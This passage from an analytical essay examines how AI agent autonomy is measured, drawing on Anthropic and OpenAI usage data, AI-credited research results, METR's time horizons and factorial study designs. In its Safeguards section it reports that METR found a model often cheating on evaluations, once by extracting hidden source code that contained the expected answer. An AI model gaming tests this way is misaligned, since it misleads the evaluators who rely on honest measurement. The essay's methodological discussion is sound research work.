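The percentages still depend on how the model divides up a session. If it also counted choosing a spreadsheet over a written report as a planning decision by the agent, the manager's share would fall from 67% to 50%. Every decision has the same weight, although the choice of goal usually matters more than the choice of format. Some decisions are also hard to attribute to one side. Claude Code often offers a choice of approaches, and the user who picks one makes the final decision, but Claude has done much of the thinking.

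Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt. The average was around 10, and some prompts led to more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The two measures therefore agree to some extent, even though the split of decisions comes from a session's content and the action count comes from its structure.

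The number of actions per prompt rose with the user's expertise. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Claude rated users' expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave instructions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. The ratings applied to the task at hand, so an experienced engineer could be rated a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language.

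Experts may bring different work to the agent, so Anthropic ran a regression that held constant the type of work, the estimated value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. The researchers also allowed for similarities between sessions by the same user. With these adjustments, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output.

These adjusted differences are much smaller than the raw ones. There are four steps from novice to expert, so if each has the same effect:

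- Actions: 1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41, or 41% more, compared with 140% more in the raw figures (12 against 5)
- Output: 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63, or 63% more, compared with about 430% more in the raw figures (3,200 words against 600)

Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from the other factors, such as the kind of task. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because none of the controls measures difficulty directly. Task value comes closest, but it estimates what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, where a tedious job can cost more than a difficult one.

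The expertise rating also depends partly on how precise the prompt is. An expert might tell the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce, which raises the rating and also gives the agent enough information to work longer before it needs another prompt. The expert's agent therefore looks more autonomous than the novice's when measured by actions per prompt, but it may have less latitude because the expert has settled questions that the novice left open.

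Anthropic checked the model's labels for types of work against automatic records. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code. Such records do not show who made a decision. The model's classifications agreed with those of a strong reference model in the majority of sessions, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because two models can make the same mistakes. Human labelling would not easily provide a better standard, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

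The study covers only interactive sessions. Non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably includes many of the runs with the least supervision. The finding that users make 70% of planning decisions may therefore overstate how much people direct the agent overall.

### What OpenAI counts as unaided

OpenAI measures whether agents finish their tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

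| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

"Unaided" here describes only what happened after a researcher delegated the task. A person still chose the work and instructed the agent in as much detail as they liked. The other 54% of the shorter tasks in October weren't necessarily failures, since an agent that succeeded after one correction was not counted as unaided.

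OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives more detail about how such estimates work. It used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, approximated difficulty by the time a person would need, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so these details may not all apply to the later figures.

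The September report counted successes with and without help, and found that agents still needed significant human steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If 60% of these tasks succeeded, for example, then fewer than 30% succeeded without help. A success rate that ignored interventions would have made the agents look at least twice as independent as they were.

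According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean that agents became twice as good. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and monitoring made up a fifth of them, the overall rate would be 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%. If monitoring made up three fifths, the rate would be about 57%, a gain of more than 20 points with no improvement in the agents. The real mix did shift in this direction, as OpenAI found a notable increase between January and August in the use of agents to monitor runs. This shift doesn't explain the whole rise, but it means the rise can't be credited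 entirely to better models.

Researchers might equally have started delegating harder work within each time band, in which case the figures would understate the agents' improvement. Grouping tasks by human time controls only roughly for difficulty, because a task that takes a person three hours may involve routine work or a subtle bug.

### Later figures and outside evidence

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the figure is for August, up from under 1% in February, and that it weights tasks by the time people would spend on them.

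Anthropic's measure differs from OpenAI's in much the same way as the two halves of Milsom's definition differ. OpenAI requires that nobody intervenes but allows a prompt of any length, while Anthropic requires a broad prompt but allows supervision. An agent that finishes a three-hour task from a page of instructions could count as unaided under OpenAI's measure without counting as leading under Anthropic's. An agent that starts from a single line and needs two corrections could count as leading but not as unaided. Because the measures differ, the figures of 46% and 26% do not show that OpenAI's agents are more autonomous.

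Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the share of research that AI performs as separate measurements. This is sensible because a company can give AI more work while watching that work more closely.

Another possible measure is the total running time of agents. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 agent workdays a day in October, an elevenfold increase. With eight-hour workdays, that is about 46 hours of agent work per researcher per day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock or nearly six running throughout a workday. This number of agents resembles the fan-out that Olsen and Goodrich calculated for robots, but fan-out counts only robots that keep making acceptable progress, whereas running time includes work that a researcher later throws away.

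Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) covers a report on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a sample of individual users, 80.6% had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times. The sample was made up of 0.1% of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries.

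The phrase "at least one" makes large requests sound more common than they may be. If only 1% of requests exceeded eight hours of human work, a person who made 30 requests would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of making at least one. Figures like these also measure what users asked for, not whether the agent finished the work or how often someone had to help.

Few outsiders can check the companies' figures. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, combines records from Claude Code with productivity data from GitHub, where developers store and review code. It defines a turn as a series of interactions with the agent bounded by human input, and deliberately avoids defining autonomy itself. Linking turns to what later happens to the code could show whether longer unattended work is good, which turn duration alone can't show. But the study comes from a vendor and still covers Claude Code, so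 it widens the range of analysts more than the range of agents studied.

The research organisation METR had much closer access to one of the companies, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The assessment also concerns the pace of research rather than the autonomy of the AI, and AI could speed up research a great deal while people still approve every important step.

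### Other influences on each measure

Any of these measures can move while the agent's independence stays the same. The table lists the most likely causes.

| Measure | Could raise it | Could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration | More ambitious tasks, a slower model | A faster model, subagents, an influx of new users |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | Light users leaving, a more permissive default | New users who keep the manual default |
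| Interruptions per turn | Longer turns, harder tasks, a slow agent | Approval of every action, users who aren't watching |
| Interventions per session | Longer sessions, harder tasks | Shorter sessions, easier tasks |
| Human involvement in tool calls | Human text that a model mistakes for supervision | Long runs that contribute many calls, review outside the logs |
| User's share of decisions | More expert users, leaving out non-interactive use | A finer count of the agent's small choices |
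| Actions per prompt | Larger tasks, more detailed prompts, a model that works in small steps | Quick questions, a model that does more in each action |
| Tasks completed unaided | Delegating easier work, overestimating the human time | Delegating harder work, users who step in early |

Task choice is the hardest of these influences to remove because it changes along with the agents. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%. Users presumably bring agents different work partly because the agents have improved, so researchers can't treat the change in tasks as noise. But if they leave it in, a trend in any of the measures reflects both what agents can do and what people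 have decided to try.

### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "significant deployment overhang". It points to the smooth growth of the longest turns and to the internal sessions in which success rose as interventions fell. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

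The last comparison is the weakest, as Anthropic warns, because it sets the five hours a person would need against the 42 minutes the agent ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which would account for the gap. A 50% success rate may also be too low for real work. Someone who has to check every result and redo half of them could reasonably decide to supervise the agent while it works.

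Short turns aren't good evidence of much unused ability either. If a user asks what a function does and Claude Code answers in 45 seconds, a more autonomous agent would have had nothing else to do. To show unused ability, researchers would need evidence that agents would have succeeded on the same tasks if people had left them alone for longer.

The internal sessions come closer to providing that evidence, but their results have two possible explanations. Staff may have learned that many of their interventions were unnecessary, which would support Anthropic's claim. Or the agent may have improved between August and December and needed less help, so that its exercised autonomy only kept pace with its capability.

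OpenAI's data suggest that much of the help is necessary, at least on long tasks. Even in October, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so although some interventions in successful runs may have been unnecessary, it is unlikely that most were. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing context or a correction.

The claim is more convincing for routine approvals. By default, Claude Code requires a person to approve each action, however well the model performs. Many experienced users turn this off but can still interrupt the agent. For small, reversible actions in software, where a test can quickly reveal a mistake, the default may well be stricter than the agent's ability requires. Anthropic accepts that users may be slower to give agents more autonomy in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's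 work can take considerable effort.

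## Reports of work done with little human help

Some of the best-known claims about autonomy credit an AI with producing a single result, such as a theorem or a program, almost alone. Three such claims from 2026 come from a group of theoretical computer scientists, Google DeepMind and a researcher at Anthropic. The results are sound, but how people and the AI divided the work is harder to establish because most of the human work took place before or after the agent's runs.

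### A spanning-tree algorithm

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An earlier method finds one in time proportional to the size of the network (linear time), but it relies on random choices. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents a linear-time method that doesn't use randomness, which settles a question that had been open for decades.

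Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three authors' account of how they produced their work. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they then verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

The word "intellectual" makes this a claim about where the ideas came from, not about how much of the authors' time the work took. Someone could tell a model to keep going fifty times without contributing an idea, and a log would record fifty interventions. Picking the most promising of five drafts may take years of expertise, but it requires no message to the model.

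The two sentences that Aaronson quotes don't include the prompts or the number of runs. They mention a mixture of two effort settings, which suggests more than one run, or at least a change of settings during a run. The problem was already famous (Aaronson's wife spent about two years on it), so the model didn't have to find a question worth asking. "Simplify and clarify" could mean anything from tidying the notation to rewriting the argument, and a reader would need to see the model's own draft to tell which.

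Even a short statement like this is still useful, because it tells readers more than a label such as "AI-assisted" would. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026), another paper on spanning trees from the same month, discloses that Claude Fable 5.2 and ChatGPT Astra 6 helped to check the results and to draft and edit the text. The same label would fit both papers, even though in the one described above the ideas came from the AI and people checked them.

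### The eigenweights paper

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, has one component that generates a solution, one that verifies it and one that revises it. The components repeat this cycle until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) credit Aletheia with all the mathematical content of a paper on "eigenweights", constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry, and say it did this work without any human intervention.

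The problem came from mathematicians who had encountered eigenweights in their own research and calculated some examples by hand. They added one family of eigenweights, for which they already knew the answer, to an internal benchmark. At first no model could solve it. When one did, they preferred its proof to their own and used it in their paper. This encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem, which it solved with techniques from a field those mathematicians didn't know well. People wrote the published version because the authors believe only humans can be accountable for a paper.

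Nobody seems to have helped with the mathematics during the run. But people already knew that the general problem was open, had worked out special cases, and had just seen a related model succeed on one of them, so they were very well placed to choose a solvable question that was still hard enough to matter.

The number of interventions is also ambiguous. In a later comparison, Feng, Trinh and colleagues mention three prompts for the eigenweights paper. There were no interventions if each prompt started a fresh run, but two if the second and third followed up on earlier answers, even if neither contained a hint. The team has published its prompts and Aletheia's outputs, so readers can examine them.

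The same comparison suggests that Aletheia's success came partly from its harness. Gemini Deep Think, an earlier agent running on the same underlying model with similar computing power, failed on all three prompts. People designed Aletheia's cycle of generating and verifying, and no count of interventions includes that work either.

Retellings tend to leave out details like these. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the process as completely independent, from "problem understanding and theory construction to final calculations". That may be a fair description of the run, but it omits that people had worked out examples first.

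Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose grading such results on two axes. One is mathematical significance, from negligible novelty (0) to a landmark breakthrough (4). The other is the AI's share of the work, graded as primarily human, human-AI collaboration, or essentially autonomous. They rate the eigenweights paper as essentially autonomous and publishable (level 2). They class another paper as a collaboration because Aletheia supplied the overall strategy and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof.

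The spanning-tree algorithm would presumably rank higher for significance. Its place on the other axis depends on whether the model produced a complete proof or only the main ideas for one, and the phrase "main ideas" is unclear on this point.

### Choosing the successes

The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider effort to test the system on research problems, and the system made no progress by itself on most of them. A report of one success leaves out how many problems were tried. Feng, Trinh and colleagues give that number for a different set of problems, the conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 that a public database then listed as open.

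| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

People did most of their work after the runs. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first narrowed down the 212 answers. Specialists then examined the remaining answers, consulted outside experts about novelty and corrected minor inaccuracies in some solutions. Together, the two groups assessed 53 answers for every new solution. If each assessment took an hour, a solution produced with no interventions would still have required 53 hours of expert time.

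Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, and many of those versions were trivial. As with the automatic renewals in the contracts task, a person could prevent such a mistake in the brief, correct it during the run, or discard the result afterwards. Only correcting it during the run would count as an intervention.

The team's work on FirstProof has the clearest division of labour between people and AI. FirstProof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians with no connection to AI companies, who had solved them but not yet published the solutions. The team pasted the problem statements into Aletheia unchanged and passed the outputs through a verification prompt fixed in advance. It ran Aletheia twice, with a different underlying model each time.

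The expert graders decided by majority that the first run solved four problems and the second solved five. The team highlights a total of six, which comes from taking the better answer to each problem. Choosing the better answer requires someone who can judge the proofs, so the extra one or two solutions depend partly on the graders. The experts disagreed about one of the six, which five of the seven accepted.

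For the same problems, OpenAI produced five solutions that experts regard as correct, but it admits that it used human guidance and didn't disclose what that guidance was. The difference between six solutions and five therefore doesn't measure a difference in autonomy.

### A compiler built by sixteen agents

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents wrote a compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. This one has 100,000 lines and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. Carlini says the agents worked in parallel "without active human intervention".

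Carlini specified the goals and a few aspects of the design, but left the agents to decide how to carry them out. The prompt told each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect. The agents chose their own tasks, without a coordinating agent, and claimed each one by writing a small file so that the others would choose something else. However, Carlini gave some agents standing roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

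Most of Carlini's own effort went into the agents' surroundings. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build and check open-source programs, and watched for mistakes so that he could design new tests to catch them. Two of the changes came after the agents ran into trouble:

- Near the end, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini built a system of automatic checks to stop new code from breaking existing code.
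- On the Linux kernel, all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one. Each agent could then look for faults in different files.

Both changes served the same purpose as a message to an agent. If a manager installs a test that fails whenever the payments page breaks, agents get much the same information as if the manager had written "you've broken the payments page again." The test also reaches every agent and keeps working when the manager is away.

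Counting by session hides this. Suppose, for illustration, that Carlini made ten such changes. A count by session would show no interventions in 2,000 sessions, even though the project had ten and each affected every later session. *MatHarness* would leave reusable tests out of the count as one-time help. That makes sense for the tests Carlini had ready at the start. It is less convincing for tests he wrote because this project was going wrong, although a later project could reuse those too.

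Carlini had already set the same task for earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile big projects. The compiler Opus 4.6 wrote could. Carlini doesn't report how much of the testing software carried over between attempts, so some of the improvement may be due to better tests.

Carlini reports that the compiler still calls GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and that he tried hard to fix this and other faults without full success. But he doesn't report his own hours, and the $20,000 covers only the model. If he spent 80 hours at $100 an hour, his time would add $8,000.

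The headline of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair only with the word "Almost", since the agents had some human help. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises one of his conclusions, that AI automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important.

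### Whether preparation and checking should count

One could reasonably object to including all this human work. A doctoral student gets credit for a theorem even if a supervisor suggested the problem, and the referee who checks the proof is not a co-author. By that standard, Aletheia deserves full credit for the eigenweights calculation, and 6.2 Astra for the main ideas of the spanning-tree algorithm.

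The objection is valid for credit but not for independence. Mathematicians normally discard their own bad proofs before anyone else sees them. Aletheia's verifier is supposed to filter out its bad proofs in the same way, but 137 of the 200 graded answers to the Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed, so the people who rejected them did part of an author's job as well as a referee's.

Some writers on automated research include this human role in their definitions. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) defines a level at which AI carries out the research but people still decide whether to accept it, and *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) includes periodic human review even at its highest level of autonomy.

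How much checking people must do also depends on the field. Carlini's agents could work unattended for long stretches because tests and GCC exposed their errors. Proof-checking software can similarly catch errors in formal mathematics, but a checked proof doesn't show who did the work. When OpenAI released a machine-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a problem in geometry, it didn't disclose the model's instructions, the computing time or the extent of human steering, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026).

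### What a report should disclose

The three accounts differ a good deal in what they let a reader reconstruct:

| | Spanning trees (the statement Aaronson quotes) | Eigenweights | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Not stated, but a famous open problem | Mathematicians who met it in their own research | Carlini, as a test for successive models |
| Brief | Not stated | Prompts published | Described, with the main goals |
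| Attempts | Not stated | One success from a wider effort that mostly failed | Earlier models tried the same task |
| Preparation by people | Not stated | Aletheia's design, worked examples, a benchmark question | Tests, scripts, the GCC comparison, agent roles |
| Checking and final form | The authors verified, simplified and clarified | Human authors wrote the final paper | Test suites, real programs and Carlini |

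Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and AI worked together on a result. Published prompts and outputs are the best starting point, because readers can check whether a follow-up message contained an idea or just told the model to continue. But a record of the exchange alone would have left out the grading of 212 answers and most of Carlini's work on the tests.

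A report therefore also needs to state how many problems and runs the success was chosen from, and whether anyone set the rule for choosing in advance. It should list the tests and tools that people built, and identify those they added after seeing the agent fail. It should include the agent's unedited output with the final version, so that readers can see what the checkers changed. It should give people's hours for preparation, supervision and checking separately, because a single total would not show whether the agent saved work or only shifted it from one stage to another.

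None of this takes much effort to record. Readers could answer most of the questions that the quoted statement leaves open if they had the prompts, the number of runs and the model's first complete draft for the spanning-tree algorithm.

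## Study designs that separate autonomy from task difficulty

A single success can't show how the same agent would have done with more or less help. To find out, an experimenter has to run the same tasks several times, changing how much the agent does alone and keeping everything else that affects success the same. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do unaided, instead varies the difficulty of the tasks and keeps the agent's independence the same.

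### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people take to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR determined how long each task takes a person. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

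METR then fits a curve for each agent:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.4 when p is 80%. The log-odds fall by β each time the human time doubles. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose an agent has α = 4.14 and β = 0.6. Its horizon is 2^6.9, or about 120 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. The chance is at least 80% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less.

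GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is about 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest results. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

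Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and most human times in the November suite are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

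The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult a task an agent can complete. METR explicitly rejects the idea that it is how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than people. The task instructions also matter for studying autonomy. METR describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can check. People and agents generally get the same instructions and tools, and nobody helps the agent during a run.

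METR gives every agent a full brief and no help on every task. Its data therefore can't show how well an agent with a 12-hour horizon would handle a one-line request, or how many of its failed runs would have succeeded with a single correction.

Comparing the horizon with results from everyday work also fails to separate autonomy from task difficulty. Faisal reports a calculation by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work at Google was about nine minutes, while an extrapolation from METR's chart was about five hours, or 33 times as long. The real tasks may have had vaguer briefs, stricter judges or harder content for the same human time. All three could contribute to the gap, but only the vaguer briefs relate to autonomy.

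### An equation with a term for autonomy

To study autonomy, an experimenter needs a second variable. Let A be 0 when the brief prescribes the steps and 1 when the agent chooses them. A simple equation for the chance of success is then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d + cA + kAd

- a is the agent's ability.
- d is the task's difficulty with prescribed steps, set to 0 for an average task.
- c is the effect of open steps on an average task.
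- k is the interaction, the change in that effect as tasks get harder.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyse METR's data using a version of the first two terms. In their version, each task has its own difficulty, and the time humans take on it only helps to predict that difficulty.

Suppose a = 1.4, c = −0.1 and k = −0.3. The equation gives these success rates for an easy task and a hard one:

| Task | Prescribed steps | Open steps |
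|---|---|---|
| Easy (d = −1) | 92% | 93% |
| Hard (d = 1) | 60% | 50% |

With more autonomy, this agent scores ten points lower on the hard task and the same on the easy one. A study that reported only the average across the two tasks would show a loss of about four points, which doesn't match the result on either task.

In METR's data, A is constant, so an agent's ability, a, already includes any effect of working unaided. No analysis of those runs can separate the two.

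### Why the same tasks must appear under every condition

Suppose freedom has no effect, so c and k are both 0. If an experimenter gives the easy task with prescribed steps and the hard one with open steps, success will still fall from 92% to 60%, entirely because of difficulty. If the experimenter instead runs each task under both conditions, subtracting one of a task's results from the other cancels the separate a and d terms and leaves c + kd, the effect of freedom on that task.

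Choosing different tasks of the same length is a poor way to hold difficulty constant. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time humans need goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises steeply. Individual tasks also depart from this trend, so two sets of 20-minute tasks may differ considerably in difficulty for an agent. Assigning tasks to conditions at random would remove the bias on average, but with 12 or 20 tasks, one condition could easily get the harder ones by chance.

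Agents are unusually well suited to a paired design because they start each run afresh, provided that the harness deletes any notes they saved. A person who has just done a task with detailed directions would still remember them when given the short brief. The experimenter can also estimate the average effect of freedom on the chosen tasks without knowing how long a person would take. Human times are needed only to estimate whether the effect grows with difficulty, so errors in them like those that ErnestScribbler examined matter much less here.

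Pairing fails if the short brief also removes facts the agent needs. The missing facts add difficulty, m, so the difference between the two briefs becomes c − m (leaving the interaction aside). A difference of −0.9 could mean that freedom reduced the log-odds by 0.9 and the missing facts had no effect, or that the missing facts caused the whole reduction. More tasks and runs would make the estimate of c − m more precise but wouldn't separate c from m. Milsom's pairs have this problem, while the pairs in GraceBench, the phone benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, largely avoid it.

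### A worked example with four briefs

A factorial design solves this problem by varying the steps and the facts separately. It tests every combination, so it needs four briefs instead of two. In the contracts task, the facts might be the folder, the three-month cut-off, the rule about automatic renewals and the four columns. When the brief leaves them out, the agent can find them all in a policy document on the shared drive.

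The success rates below are invented:

| | Prescribed steps | Open steps | Effect of open steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the brief | 80% | 78% | −2 points |
| Facts left to be found | 62% | 55% | −7 points |
| Effect of leaving the facts to be found | −18 points | −23 points | |

Success falls from 80% with the fullest brief to 55% with the barest, and the other two briefs show that most of this loss is due to missing information. Leaving out the facts lowers success by 18 points when the steps are prescribed and by 23 when they are open, which is 72% to 92% of the gap. Freedom to choose the steps accounts for the remaining 2 to 7 points. An experimenter who used only the fullest and barest briefs might attribute all 25 points to autonomy.

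There is no single correct split, because the two changes interact. Leaving the steps open lowers the success rate by five points more when the agent also has to find the facts. Perhaps an agent with a list of steps always looks up the policy because the list includes that step, while an agent that plans for itself sometimes starts with the spreadsheet. Open steps lower the log-odds of success by 0.12 when the agent has the facts and by 0.29 when it doesn't, so the interaction remains on the scale that the equation uses.

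Writing these briefs takes care, because a step can reveal a fact. "Open the Legal folder" gives the agent both its next step and the location of the contracts. In the version that leaves the agent to find the facts, the step would have to be "Find the folder that holds the supplier contracts."

The same design works for approvals if the brief stays fixed and the harness either holds each action until a person approves it or lets it through. But a refusal can give the agent information. If the manager rejects a list "because it includes automatic renewals", the agent learns one of the missing rules. A third condition, in which the manager can accept or reject but not explain, would show how much of any improvement comes from the explanations.

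Each extra factor multiplies the number of runs. With 50 tasks, three models and six runs of each combination, testing four briefs takes 3,600 runs. Adding approvals as a third factor with two settings would double that to 7,200.

### Run length and success

Most existing logs don't come from studies designed to separate autonomy from task difficulty. Researchers can still hold either the agent or the task constant when they analyse these logs, but the result can reverse depending on which they hold constant.

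In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined whether long runs are a sign of failure. They used 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

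Two invented agents show how both results can be true:

| Agent | Steps on each easy task | Easy tasks solved | Steps on each hard task | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 9 of 10 | 60 | 5 of 10 |
| Hasty | 20 | 6 of 10 | 40 | 1 of 10 |

The careful agent's failures average 57 steps and its successes 47, because most of its failures are on hard tasks, which take longer. The hasty agent's failures average 34 steps and its successes 23, for the same reason. On the easy tasks, however, successes average 32 steps and failures 24, because more of the successes come from the careful agent, which takes more steps. On the hard tasks, successes average 57 steps and failures 47. The example gives no evidence that extra steps help or hurt, since each agent always takes the same number of steps on tasks of the same kind.

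The real data fit this explanation. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, and agents that read more of the code before their first edit tended to solve more tasks. To test whether the extra steps themselves matter, a researcher would have to vary the step limit while keeping the agent and task the same. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't even compare an agent's success on a task with its failure on the same one. They recommend factorial designs that combine every model with every harness.

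The reversal is a problem for using running time or number of steps as a measure of autonomy. Such a measure could correlate with failure in one analysis and with success in another, even if both analyses used the same logs.

### Safeguards

A grader should require only what every version of the brief states or lets the agent find. If only the brief with prescribed steps mentions sorting the contracts by department, the grader has to accept any order.

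An experimenter should also decide before the first run how to score runs that use forbidden methods, and state the prohibition in every brief. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. An agent that chooses its own steps may have more opportunities to cheat, so the scoring rule alone could determine whether that freedom appears to help or harm performance.

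Human solvers can confirm that the short brief is sufficient. They should have the right skills but no inside knowledge, since someone who has worked in the office for years would fill the gaps from memory. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelance contractors, who have about the right background for this purpose. If two skilled people produce different but defensible spreadsheets, the experimenter has to accept both or add the missing fact to the brief.

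Testing each brief on four people would catch only the worst gaps. If half of all readers would fail with a brief, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time. Recording how long people take also helps. If they succeed with both briefs but need twice as long with the short one, leaving out the facts has added work without making the task impossible.

The experimenter also has to check that the agent's behaviour changed, because agents may ignore a list of steps or follow the same route without one. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept asking for instructions even when they had permission to act alone. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of coding agents, one harness gave about 350 characters of instructions and another gave 5,602, including an eight-phase workflow. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the two harnesses led to nearly identical behaviour on the study's main measures. An experimenter who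 had labelled these instructions "high autonomy" and "low autonomy" would have compared two conditions that hardly differed in practice.

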